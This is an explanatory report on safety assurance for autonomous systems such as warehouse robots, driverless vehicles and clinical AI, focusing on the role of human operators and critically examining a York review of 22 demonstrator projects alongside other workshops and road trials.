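# Gaps in the safety assurance of autonomous systems and the role of human operators

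## Safety assurance and the people who operate autonomous systems

An autonomous system is a machine that can carry out a task without a person controlling it from moment to moment. Some have existed for decades, such as the driverless trains on London's Docklands Light Railway, where barriers keep people off the tracks and signals keep the trains apart. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) contrasts such railways, which have good safety records, with newer systems that work in far less controlled places, such as cars on public roads and robots that share a factory floor with workers. AI is now also used where a person still makes the decision, as in hospitals and ambulance control rooms.

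Before an organisation uses an autonomous system where it could injure people, someone has to show that it is safe enough. Engineers call this work safety assurance, which means producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Much of it concerns the machine, but people also advise, supervise, rescue and restart these systems, and an employer decides how many people do this and how well they know the job.

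### From hazard to safety case

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a robot carrying pallets towards a person in a warehouse aisle. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity, and it never falls to zero. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), a set of rules on risk assessment, therefore requires people to reduce a risk until further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The remaining risk can still be high, so someone with the authority must also decide whether to tolerate it.

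A safety requirement states what the system must do to control a hazard. Suppose the robot travels at 2 metres per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It travels one metre before it starts braking and another before it stops. The requirement might then be to detect anyone in the robot's path at three metres or more, and to travel no more than two metres after detecting them before stopping.

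Verification checks whether the robot meets that requirement, for instance by measuring its stopping distance under full load. Validation checks whether the requirement is right for the real warehouse. A robot could pass every braking test and still hit a worker who steps out from behind a rack one metre ahead, because whoever wrote the requirement pictured people standing in open aisles.

A safety case combines all of this to explain to a third party, such as a regulator, why one can reasonably conclude that a system is safe enough for a stated use (Kelly, 2003, *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*). It has a claim, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. For the robot, the top claim could be that it is acceptably safe for people on foot in this warehouse when it travels at up to 2 metres per second on a dry, level floor. A much simplified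 case might break that claim down as follows.

| Smaller claim | Why the top claim needs it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The robot detects a person in its path at three metres or more | It cannot stop for someone it has not detected | Trials with people standing, crouching and carrying boxes |
| It stops within two metres of detecting them | This leaves a metre to spare | Brake tests under full load on the same floor |
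| It stops if its camera or computer fails | A failure must not leave it moving blind | Failure analysis, and tests with the camera unplugged |
| Nobody can step into its path at close range | No brake can help at one metre | A site survey, and barriers where racks hide people |
| The worker who restarts a stopped robot checks the aisle first | A restart could drive it into the person it stopped for | Observation of real shifts, including short-staffed ones |

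An engineer can check the claims in the second and third rows in a test hall. The claim in the last row is about a worker who may restart robots forty times a shift and find the aisle empty nearly every time. If the only support for that claim is a line in the manual, the safety case has an assurance gap, which is a claim that the case needs but that the available evidence or methods do not support.

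The definition of a safety case gives no reason to leave that row out. The UK Ministry of Defence counts people, processes and organisational arrangements as possible parts of the "system" whose safety the case has to justify, and Kelly counts operating procedures. After reviewing a number of safety cases, Kelly criticised the argument in many of them, which presented hundreds of pages of failure analysis without explaining how it related to the safety objectives.

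Safety cases spread after disasters such as the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform and the Clapham rail crash, both in 1988. Earlier regulation had mostly set detailed rules for operators to follow. The newer standards, in Kelly's account, required operators to argue that their systems were safe. Driverless cars are now coming under the same approach. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says it is built around a safety case. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), and they must keep reporting on its performance once it is on the road.

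### Where the system is meant to work, and what it has learned

Nobody can argue that something is safe in every context, even something as simple as a house brick, which is Kelly's example. For automated vehicles, the context is called the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". These can include weather, place, time of day and type of road. The term works equally well for other machines. A warehouse robot's domain, for example, includes a dry, level floor.

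Under guidance from the University of York, developers who have defined a vehicle's operating domain should also show that the vehicle drives safely inside it, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The vehicle can reach that state by itself, for example by pulling over, or by handing control back to a driver. Handing back control brings a person into the safety case at a bad moment, because the vehicle has just met conditions its designers did not build it for. McDermid and colleagues warn that handing back control is sometimes impracticable or unethical, and that the system must then stay safe outside its domain too.

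The software that must recognise people and road conditions is often a learned component, which is harder to specify and inspect than ordinary software. With ordinary software, an engineer writes down what the program should do, and a reviewer can trace each requirement to the code that meets it. With machine learning, developers supply examples, such as thousands of pictures with and without people for the robot, and training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes a rule for what a person looks like, so, as McDermid and colleagues put it, the objectives "are not directly defined". If every worker in the pictures wore a yellow vest, the component may have learned to detect vests, and a reviewer is unlikely to discover this by reading the numbers, because they contain no readable rule.

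Assurance therefore leans heavily on tests with examples that the developers kept out of training. These say little about situations unlike the test examples. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, cite a 2019 study by Tschandl and colleagues in which software classified skin lesions more accurately than clinicians did, as long as the images resembled its training data. On images from outside that set its performance fell significantly. (Where the accidents that matter are rare, the sheer amount of testing becomes a problem as well.)

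### What people do around the machine

People fill four roles around these systems, and a safety case needs different evidence for each.

- Some decide with AI advice. An ambulance call-taker sees an alert that a caller may be describing a cardiac arrest, or an intensive care doctor sees a suggested drug dose. The accuracy of the advice matters, but so does what the person does with it, especially when it is wrong.
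- Some stand by to take over, like the driver who sits behind the wheel of a car that is steering itself.
- Some supervise from a distance. These remote operators advise, watch over or drive a vehicle or ship from elsewhere, sometimes several at once, and they know only what the sensors and the data link bring them.
- Some manage the organisation. They may never touch the system, but they set the staffing, training and workload of everyone who does.

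People in the first three roles are operators because they use, supervise or can take over from the system while it works. Managers shape the conditions for all of them. Preston and colleagues list workload, staffing levels, competency and skill mix among the organisational factors that help or hinder the use of a technology. They treat the AI as one element of a work system that also includes the people, their tasks and tools, their surroundings and the organisation.

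SAE International's *J3016* (2018), the best-known classification of automated driving, also defines its levels by the roles of the human user, the driving automation and the rest of the vehicle. At level 2 the driver must supervise constantly. At level 3 the system drives but can call on the person to take over, and at levels 4 and 5 it no longer relies on the person to do so. McDermid and colleagues think shared control at around levels 2 and 3 may carry higher risks than levels 4 and 5, because people find it hard to supervise automation and to take over from it. The new UN rules do not avoid this problem, since their scope includes level 3, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

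Three terms help describe what can go wrong when people operate autonomous systems. Handover is the transfer of control from an automated system to a person, or from a person to the system. Situation awareness is the operator's understanding of what is happening and what is about to happen. A driver who looks up from a phone can take the steering wheel within a second but may need longer to realise that the van ahead is braking. Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system by a person who has come to rely on it. The term sounds critical, but a warehouse worker who stops looking down an aisle does so because experience has shown that it is nearly always empty.

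### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of these problems, is older than any of the systems above. It is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who think operators are unreliable will try to replace them with automation. But designers can automate only what they know how to automate, so the operator keeps the remaining tasks, which tend to be the hard ones. In practice, the operator is left to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

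Operators need skill to take over from a machine, and they lose that skill if they don't use it. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one makes it overshoot and swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent months watching a machine do the work may have become an inexperienced one. Operators are also asked to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when the job requires more skill than usual.

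Operators who have to step in suddenly also lack knowledge of the current state of the process. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has no such time and must act on minimal information. This is the problem of situation awareness at handover, although the original description uses neither term.

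Monitoring an automated system is harder than it looks. Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators stop checking equipment that has worked well for a long time. Making them write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, if a company installed the computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

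Bainbridge recommended that operators practise manual control, either for a short spell in every shift or on a simulator. But no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Better automation also gives operators less practice on the job, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. She argued that a person can handle a failure that leaves several minutes to think, but that one developing within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concluded, nobody should build the plant.

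The short 1983 paper reports no new experiment. It argues from other people's studies and from control-room practice, and some of the studies it cites point the other way. In one, pilots facing an emergency with their aircraft planned further ahead when the autopilot was flying, presumably because it freed them to think. Automation can therefore help an operator in trouble, though how much depends on the task and the workload. The mechanisms the paper describes, loss of skill and poor awareness of the current situation, are plausible for a driver or a ship's supervisor, but the size of their effect needs to be measured in each particular job.

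A later response, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), objects to treating the variability of human performance as a liability, arguing that training, procedures and automation work only because of it. Bainbridge had seen part of this. Written procedures cannot cover every event, so plants train operators to follow instructions and then rely on those same operators to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack.

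In a safety case, "a person will take over" is a claim like the ones in the warehouse table. It needs evidence that the person is paying attention, has practised recently and has enough time to respond, on a night shift as well as on the day of the trial.

### Trials of assurance

Demonstrator projects, which are funded trials on real or realistic autonomous systems, can test whether assurance methods supply such evidence. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme funded 26 of them between 2018 and 2023, on subjects including ambulance calls, fruit-picking robots and mine-inspection drones, according to the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*. Of the programme's £12 million, £10 million came from Lloyd's Register Foundation and about £2 million from the university, according to the programme's *AAIP Programme Overview* (2018). Preston and colleagues later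 reviewed 22 of the projects to see which had studied the people and the organisation around the technology.

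## What the York review of 22 demonstrator projects found

Preston and colleagues presented their review in a short paper at the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium in York in February 2025. The three researchers examined 22 projects to see where the teams had taken a human-centred approach, then judged where one would have helped the others. They defined a human-centred approach as studying how the AI and the other parts of a work system affect one another. A team that only checks whether its algorithm meets somebody's need does not qualify.

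Seven of the projects were in health and social care, four in the automotive industry, three in the maritime sector, two each in manufacturing and aviation, and one each in mining, space, agriculture and quarrying. One team worked on satellites that spot wildfires, another worked on robots for people's homes, and a group at Swansea University studied the law for autonomous ships and the staff of their remote control centres. Neglecting the work system matters more in some of these projects than in others, because a care robot, for example, has far more people around it than a satellite does.

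### What teams called human-centred

Preston and colleagues report that many teams assumed a system was human-centred if it worked in a setting where it directly affected people. Their example is SafeSCAD, whose team built a neural network to predict how a driver would respond when an automated car handed back control. In its final report, the team called the result a human-centred framework. The team had studied how the driver and the AI interact and had involved users in the evaluation. The reviewers thought this fell short of their own definition, but conceded that people may understand the term differently.

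The term "human-centred" can affect what people accept as evidence. A manufacturer could ask the warehouse workers who restart stopped robots what they want from the restart screen, and improve it until they like it. This is worth doing, and most people would call it human-centred, but it gives no evidence that a worker on a short-staffed night shift looks down the aisle before restarting the robot. If the manufacturer's safety case cites a "human-centred design process" to support the claim that workers look first, a reader could easily miss the gap.

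The EU AI Act and the OECD's AI principles both draw on human-centred AI. Preston and colleagues worry that developers will take the term to mean only that the algorithm should meet a perceived human need. SafeSCAD is their one detailed example, and they do not report how many teams used the term this way.

### The work system and its hazards

The reviewers found that only one of the 22 teams applied a method for understanding the wider work system. That team worked on ASSIST, a project on an AI alert for ambulance calls. They used observations and interviews to describe the control room with SEIPS, a model that divides a work system into six elements. Preston and colleagues thought many of the other projects would have benefited from a similar method, and they return several times to MeSAPro, a project on fruit-picking robots.

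Agricultural workers make up 1% of the UK workforce but suffer 20% of workplace deaths, according to the University of York's *Medium-Sized AGV for soft-fruit Production (MeSAPro)*. The University of Lincoln and the company Saga Robotics had already developed robots that monitor, harvest and carry soft fruit on real farms. The MeSAPro team described four scenarios in which people and robots would work together, analysed the hazards in each and looked for ways to control them. The team added a system that detects people to the robot's safety software and began formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that the parts of the robot that sense, interpret and decide meet their safety requirements.

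Preston and colleagues noted that the team had scored each hazard's severity, but they could not tell whether it had considered the full system, so some hazards could be missing from the list. They suggested that the team could have improved its scenarios by studying the work system, and could have used STPA, a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe control actions by people as well as machines.

An invented example illustrates this kind of hazard. Suppose a farm pays its pickers by weight and uses a robot that stops whenever somebody comes close. A stopped robot blocks the row and costs the pickers money, so they learn to squeeze past it or stay just outside its stopping range. The person detector works as designed, but the pay scheme, the narrow row and the stopping rule together create a hazard. An engineer who analyses only the robot has little reason to ask how the farm pays people.

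The reviewers do not name any hazard that the MeSAPro team overlooked. They argue that the project "could have" benefited from a wider analysis. This is a reasonable judgement about where other hazards might exist, but it does not show that a hazard was there or that the team's own method would have missed it. A second team that had not seen the original hazard list could test this by applying STPA to the same four scenarios, with the help of pickers and supervisors, and then comparing the two lists. Preston and colleagues report no such comparison for any of the 22 projects.

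Some teams did look for hazards more widely. The SUCCESS project used STPA on quarrying machinery, and a manufacturing project used it on a collaborative robot, which shares a workspace with people. TIGARS, a project on automated vehicles, combined STPA with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). Analysts use FRAM to map how work activities depend on each other and examine how ordinary variations in them could combine to cause problems. Preston and colleagues count these projects among a minority that took a human-centred approach to safety.

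That is hard to reconcile with the statement that only ASSIST applied a method for understanding the work system, since FRAM can serve that purpose. TIGARS also appears in the paper both as a project that should have studied the work system and as one that took a human-centred view of safety. The reviewers may have set ASSIST apart because its researchers went to see how people worked. That would be a sensible distinction, since an engineer can carry out STPA from diagrams without meeting anyone who does the job, but the reviewers do not explain it.

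### Users, handover and training

Preston and colleagues found that consulting stakeholders was one of the most common human-centred practices. Stakeholders can include people who never operate the system, such as regulators, manufacturers and managers. In the healthcare project SAFR, for example, researchers questioned manufacturers about the stages of AMLAS, York's method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component, so that they could write guidance for developers and regulators.

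The reviewers' main example is ALADDIN, in which University College London worked with the National Oceanography Centre on software that detects faults in autonomous marine vehicles. The team convened a panel to discuss how people and AI would work together at sea, how transparent the AI should be and what data it would need. Experts currently pilot and monitor these vehicles, according to the University of York's *Assuring Long-term Autonomy through Detection and Diagnosis of Irregularities in Normal operation*. These experts would probably receive the software's warnings, and could tell the developers how many false alarms they would tolerate before ignoring them. Preston and colleagues do not report whether any of these experts sat on the panel.

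Researchers on ALMI, a project on robots for assisted living, surveyed potential users as well as medical staff and caregivers about what they would need from a robot in their daily routines. Preston and colleagues want teams to consult both users and other stakeholders, and suggest that each team draw up a "people map" of everyone involved, as ASSIST did. They do not report how many of the 22 teams consulted users, or how many consulted only other stakeholders.

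Even a good survey of future users leaves a large part of the safety case unsupported, because it records what people expect to need from a machine they have not lived with. It cannot measure automation complacency, since a caregiver cannot say in advance how often she will check a robot that has never dropped anything. Measuring complacency requires observing the robot in use.

Preston and colleagues give much the same warnings about handover and skills as Bainbridge. They add that people who supervise several ships from shore may have too much to attend to and may feel displaced. These warnings come from a 2020 paper by Sujan, Habli and two colleagues, not from anything that went wrong in the 22 projects.

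The projects the reviewers cite here did pay attention to the operator. In one project, University of the West of England (UWE) researchers studied physically assistive robots for healthcare. They ran experiments on practical uses that therapists, paid carers and other potential users had helped identify. They also reviewed the literature and ran a survey to find out what training a healthcare professional would need to operate such a robot, and planned to use the results for training material and industry standards.

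An air traffic control project called WIZARD used the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person secretly plays the part of the automation so designers can watch how users work with it before anyone has built it. This is a cheap way to study interaction early on, but it is limited for safety work because the hidden person may not make the mistakes that the finished software will make. Users may therefore learn to trust a more sensible system than the one they will eventually get.

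The review therefore gives good reasons to study handover and training, but little basis for estimating how many of the projects neglected them. The SafeSCAD team studied handover more directly than any of these projects did, but the reviewers discuss it only as an example of loose terminology.

### SAM and the count of one

SAM, a project on intravenous medication in intensive care, may contradict the claim about ASSIST. Preston and colleagues describe SAM as a study of "the clinical system rather than the technology itself" in a table of project descriptions taken from the programme, but do not mention the project again.

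Preparing and giving intravenous drugs is complicated, and staff often make mistakes. The SAM team asked whether existing assurance methods were adequate for infusion devices that make some of these decisions themselves. The University of York reports that the team wrote four scenarios with different levels of automation and used them to find out how stakeholders thought about risk, handover and accident investigation. The team then applied three kinds of analysis: FRAM; the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, in which an analyst breaks a task into steps and asks what errors a person could make at each; and an analysis from NHS Digital, then the health service's technology body.

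The team's recommendations overlap with much of what Preston and colleagues later asked for:

- Analyse hazards across the clinical pathway or the whole clinical system.
- Train clinicians so that they keep their core skills and know the limits of the AI.
- Design for situation awareness, for handover and for the ways in which human performance varies.
- Consider how the device changes the patient's experience and the relationship between patient and clinician.

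In the University of York's *A systems perspective of AI in healthcare*, Sujan points out that a nurse who checks an infusion pump also finds out how the patient feels. If a hospital installs a pump that adjusts itself, the nurse has one less reason to visit the bed. Even if the pump gives every dose correctly, the nurse might take longer to notice that the patient is getting worse. A test of the pump alone would not reveal this, because the change is in what the nurse does.

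SAM meets Preston and colleagues' definition of a human-centred approach at least as well as the quarrying project does, but they credit only ASSIST. One possible defence is that the ASSIST researchers could observe an existing control room, while the SAM team worked with scenarios about devices that hospitals might use in future. Preston and colleagues do not make this argument.

The reviewers also leave projects other than SAM undiscussed. Ten of the 22 appear only in the table, and some of those ten are about people. Researchers on RECOLL, for example, studied movements, accidental contacts and near misses between workers and robots on a prototype production line where tasks often switched between them. Preliminary work in another project, Social credibility, found that hazard analyses often overlook the social effects of assistive robots, which would have supported the reviewers' case.

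The paper has no coding scheme, a written set of rules that would have helped two people reading the same project report record the same answer about, say, whether the project studied the work system. The reviewers also do not say which documents they read for each project, whether more than one of them judged it, or whether they asked the teams about work that never reached a report. They mostly use words such as "some" and "several" instead of numbers. Readers therefore cannot reproduce the overall judgement, although they can check the individual examples.

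### The four missing projects

Preston and colleagues write that the programme supported 22 projects, but the University of York's *AAIP Demonstrators* lists 26. The four not in the review are all in health and social care, and at least three dealt with people or organisations.

Sujan himself led one of the demonstrator projects, Human factors in AI. It produced a white paper with eight principles for using AI in healthcare, including workload, situation awareness, training and relationships between staff and patients. The University of York's *Safer AI in healthcare* describes the approach as considering the whole system, and reports that the white paper influenced BS 30440, a British standard for validating healthcare AI. The project arguably did not study any particular work system, since it produced general guidance for developers and regulators.

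The second project was about how health services can learn from accidents involving autonomous systems. Nottingham University Business School's *Autonomous incidents* lists Carl Macrae as investigator and dates the work to 2023–2024. His team planned to work with the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, to construct a detailed imaginary failure, possibly one in which an AI system for medical images misses a diagnosis in many patients. According to the University of York's *Autonomous incidents*, the team would trace the technical, organisational and regulatory causes of the failure, then simulate the response and investigation. The project was therefore mainly about the organisation around the technology.

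Human-Centred Explainability examined how an AI system should explain itself to clinicians. The University of York reports that the team reviewed the literature, interviewed clinicians in three rounds and held workshops. This is closer to ALMI's consultation of users than to the study of a whole workplace. The remaining project, TEA-DH, appears to have contributed to an online platform where teams can build and share assurance cases.

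The reviewers do not explain why these four are missing. They describe their sample as completed projects that focused on developing AI, robotic or autonomous technologies. Some of the missing projects may have finished too late, and one, Human factors in AI, did not develop a technology. But the review includes the SAM team, which studied a clinical system, and the Swansea group, which studied the law.

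How much the omission matters depends on what counts as studying the work system. The table gives three possible rules.

| What counts | Projects that qualify | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A method for understanding the work system, as Preston and colleagues judged it | ASSIST | 1 of 22 |
| Any project mainly about the wider clinical or organisational system | ASSIST, SAM, Human factors in AI, Autonomous incidents | 4 of 26 |
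| Any of those, or a hazard analysis with STPA or FRAM | The same four, TIGARS, SUCCESS and the collaborative robot project | 7 of 26 |

If Human-Centred Explainability and TEA-DH also counted, the total would be nine of 26, or about a third. The missing projects bias the count downwards, and "one in 22" is more precise than the evidence supports. The broader finding still holds, because even a generous count leaves most projects without a study of the work system. However, these counts rest mainly on short descriptions, and some teams may have done more than those mention.

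The omission also hides a difference between sectors. Four of the 11 health projects qualify under the middle rule, compared with none of the 15 outside health. Three of those 15 qualify under the widest rule, all because of the hazard analysis they used. On this evidence, the gap is much wider on farms, on roads and at sea than in hospitals.

### The reviewers' position and their reply

All three reviewers are at the University of York, and the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, which succeeded the programme, supported their paper. Habli is also a co-author of AMLAS and of SACE, York's method for building a safety case for a whole autonomous system. Despite these ties, the reviewers criticised the programme's projects. For example, they argued that a team working on AI advice for sepsis treatment could have looked at the wider work system at several stages of their centre's AMLAS method.

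Preston and colleagues conclude that the field needs a human-centred assurance framework, and they intend to develop one. This may also give them a reason to find that existing projects lack what the framework would provide. The finding could still be right, but it would carry more weight if someone outside York repeated the review with written criteria.

The paper makes modest claims. It calls its results "reflections" that may need further research or thought, and describes the work as a start on the framework, with a scoping review of the literature to follow. A loose reading of the projects is a reasonable method for that purpose, because it can show which questions to ask. It takes no coding scheme to see that a fruit-picking robot will work among people whose habits and working conditions affect its safety. But these caveats do not justify the sentence about ASSIST, which is a factual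 claim about all 22 projects and the one that readers are most likely to repeat.

### The programme's own account

A separate publication covers all 26 projects. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review* describes it as a showcase of their breadth, impact and legacies. According to UCL's *Our ALADDIN demonstrator project was featured in the Lloyd's Register Foundation newsletter!* (2024), the Foundation had featured it in a newsletter by late November 2024, a few months before Preston and colleagues presented their paper. Both are York reviews of the demonstrator projects, but they have different purposes. The 26-project review presents what the projects achieved, and the University of York's *Assuring autonomy for the benefit of all* places it on a page about the impact of the centre's research.

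Impact of this kind is weak evidence about safety in use, though some of the achievements are substantial and a funder has good reason to want an account of them. For the Human factors in AI project, the University of York reports about 2,500 page visits and downloads of the white paper in its first year, as well as the influence on the British standard. This shows that the work reached people, but not whether any hospital changed its staffing or training as a result, or whether patients were safer.

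The compilation helps put the criticisms in proportion. According to the Lloyd's Register Foundation, the 26 projects represent over £5.5 million of investment, an average of about £210,000 each. A team developing and testing a robot on that budget may sensibly leave the study of pay, staffing and shift patterns for later. Most of these projects were research, and a research project can leave a question open without endangering anyone. The omission becomes an assurance gap when a farm or hospital relies on the results in its own safety case and assumes that the researchers studied the people who would work with the machine.

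## Whether other reviews find the same gaps

The York review covers one programme and comes from the university that ran it. Other reviews and expert workshops report many of the same problems, especially with the operator's role. But few examined whether project teams had studied the workplace, the subject of Preston and colleagues' main criticism. Several also share people, projects or funders with the York review or with each other.

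### The operator's role

On 2 September 2024, six UK regulatory and assurance bodies met at the University of Manchester to discuss autonomous inspection robots. They included the Health and Safety Executive, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Civil Aviation Authority. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues report in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) that speakers from the six bodies described the difficulties they foresee and the evidence they expect. Small groups then discussed four cases: a ground robot that looks for landslips beside railways, a robot that photographs a radioactive room, underwater robots that inspect pier poles, and a fire-fighting drone.

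Participants wanted developers to work out how much supervision a robot needs, how to train the supervisors, and how to keep them informed when automation reduces their situation awareness. They also expected a safety case to cover foreseeable misuse by operators and to show that operators can intervene effectively, for which a line in the manual would not be enough.

Participants also asked for safety mechanisms that work without human oversight. Both requests make sense for a robot under a pier, because an operator may be able to stop it one minute and lose contact with it the next. But the developer has to decide which hazards the operator controls and which the robot must handle alone. Abeywickrama and colleagues list choosing the right level of automation for each function as an open challenge.

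The report groups the regulators' answers under its own centre's research themes to keep the regulators anonymous. Readers therefore can't tell whether one regulator or all six raised situation awareness, although the report describes human supervision as a recurring concern across several sectors.

*Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities*, a July 2026 preprint, reports another workshop where practitioners also identified a gap in "human-autonomy teaming", meaning how people and an automated system work together. The researchers compared principles for assuring human organisations, software and AI, and combined them into 20 precepts. Some principles for human organisations carried over to AI more directly than through software assurance. The researchers think this may help explain worries that accountability and human oversight erode when AI is introduced into safety-critical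 work.

The practitioners also named data governance and explainability as gaps. However, the researchers had convened them to check face validity, meaning whether the comparison looked right to experienced people. This is a sensible first check on a list of principles, but weak evidence of how often real projects have these gaps.

### Whether teams studied the workplace

In June 2024, 30 people spent five days at the Lorentz Center in the Netherlands discussing how to build reliable autonomous systems. The workshop brought together two research communities, one that verifies systems mathematically and one that designs software agents. The resulting report, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026), compares 11 case studies by human role, hazards, verification methods, evidence and open problems.

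People have important roles in most of the cases. In DAISY, a prototype that suggests diagnoses to staff in hospital emergency departments, a clinician makes the final decision. People supervise the fire-fighting drone and an underwater vehicle, and in a French army challenge they direct several robots from inside a vehicle. One group at the workshop scored the cases from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics. All the cases scored 4 or 5 for risk, but the scores for how quickly a person would have to take over ranged from 1 to 5. Although the group called its scores subjective, this wide range suggests that evidence about operators in one case may be of little use in another.

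None of the 11 entries for verification methods lists observing or interviewing operators at work. Most list simulation, mathematical analysis or runtime verification (software that checks the system against its requirements while it runs). The closest entries are a "stakeholder review" for DAISY and physical experiments in which a robot hands a table leg to a person.

This fits the York finding, but the evidence is limited. A short table entry can leave out work a team did, and specialists in mathematical verification will tend to choose cases that use it. It can also be hard to tell who took part in a project. Farrell and colleagues write that clinicians and patients collaborated on DAISY, but elsewhere they list patients among the groups it excludes.

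*Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers a much wider range of AI, including chatbots and deepfakes. Responsible AI UK, a publicly funded research programme, produced it with the European Trustworthy AI Association. The organisers reviewed lessons from earlier work, including the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme and France's Confiance.ai, which developed engineering methods for machine learning in critical systems. They then held a workshop in London on 8 April 2025, with 46 listed participants from universities, companies and other bodies.

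They concluded that involving users and domain experts from the start makes AI systems more trustworthy and usable, but that meaningful co-production "remains the exception rather than the norm". Preston and colleagues found that consulting stakeholders was one of the most common human-centred practices. Both findings can be true, because a team can consult users through a panel or survey without giving them much influence over the design.

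### From simulation to the field

Farrell and colleagues describe a "reality gap" between the models engineers verify and the machines they deploy. One of their cases is a robot arm for catching space debris. The team wrote 20 requirements for it, including avoiding collisions and choosing a good place to grip. They tested the system in simulation and on physical equipment, and found that hardware limitations affected some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

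The gap is probably wider for people. Another case uses a simulated warehouse, where software checks that an overhead robot keeps a safe distance from a human operator. The simulated worker moves only as programmed, so it will not squeeze past a robot to protect a day's pay unless the programmer anticipated that. The simulation can therefore test whether the robot keeps its distance, but not how real workers will behave once the robot starts to slow them down.

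The regulators in Manchester wanted both simulation and physical tests, with trials in restricted areas before wider use. Starting in restricted areas protects the public, but those areas may lack the traffic, time pressure and interruptions that make an operator's job difficult.

### Data, explanations and responsibility

Farrell and colleagues also warn that good results on test data may not carry over to the real world. In one of their examples, a system mistakes a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. The consequences of an error matter as well as its frequency. Mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign may be much less serious than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign, but both count as one error in a simple accuracy score.

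This problem also occurs outside Britain. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from Germany's ExamAI project, reports that two German research projects on automated driving did not consider the safety argument for data-driven AI models in detail.

Explainability is harder to turn into a single requirement, because people need explanations for different purposes. A regulator may ask whether the developers tested enough, an operator may ask what the machine will do next, and an accident investigator may ask which component failed. Responsible AI UK adds that large language models' explanations do not necessarily show why the models behaved as they did. An operator given such an explanation could therefore become more confident without being better informed.

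The London workshop also discussed what happens after deployment. Many AI systems go into use without a clear plan for continued evaluation, even though the data, the rules and sometimes the model itself will change. An earlier series of US workshops had reached a similar conclusion. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Assured Autonomy* that assurance is "context-dependent and not once-and-for-all".

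Responsibility is difficult to assign when one company supplies the data, another the model and a third the finished product. Responsible AI UK warns that such supply chains make it hard to know what affects a system's performance, let alone who is liable. Preston and colleagues cite research on a related problem inside organisations, where people can miss hazards if nobody clearly has the job of monitoring the technology's status.

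### Road trials with an operator on board

Australia held 32 trials of automated vehicles in the four years from 2016, many with state funding. For the National Transport Commission's *Lessons learned from automated vehicle trials in Australia* (2020), officials consulted more than 80 stakeholders, including governments, technology companies, insurers and road users. Twenty-two of the trials used shuttle buses with a top speed of about 25 km/h. Every shuttle carried a human operator who could take control with a joystick, as a condition of its permit. TRL's *Remote operation of CAVs*, a summary of research for a British trial project, reports that UK test vehicles typically carried a safety driver and a test assistant.

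An operator on board makes a trial safer but its results harder to interpret. If a shuttle finishes a year without a collision, the vehicle and its operator were safe together, on that route and at that speed. A company that wants to remove the operator also needs to know how often the operator stepped in and what would have happened if they hadn't.

The National Transport Commission found that states often did not share the lessons from their trials, and argued that clearer objectives could lead to better evaluation and more sharing. Responsible AI UK makes a similar complaint about AI failures, and wants public bodies to publish the results of their AI trials, including failures and the reasons for them.

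The safety operators in one British trial described their role in detail. In 2023 the MultiCAV project ran an automated minibus around a business park in Oxfordshire, and later to a railway station along roads with speed limits of up to 40 mph. For *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024) interviewed the trainer and all six safety operators, and spoke to the operators again during the second service. Neither service had a safety incident or near miss.

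The operators recommended no changes to their training, and the trainer was also satisfied with it. But the operators had mixed views of what the automated system could do, so Flower and colleagues recommended explaining its capabilities more clearly in future. A safety case that cited only the operators' satisfaction would not have revealed this problem.

During the second service, the operators trusted the bus more and intervened less often for safety reasons. They thought the technology had improved, and it may well have. But automation complacency could also reduce interventions, and interviews cannot separate the two. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare the operators' accounts with objective measures such as takeover times. None of the operators reported difficulty concentrating, but people may not notice their own lapses of attention.

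The conditions were also favourable. The bus company chose experienced drivers, partly for their positive attitude to the trial, and usually put two staff on the bus. Automation experts were often on board as well. An ordinary service with one operator, chosen by availability, would need its own evidence.

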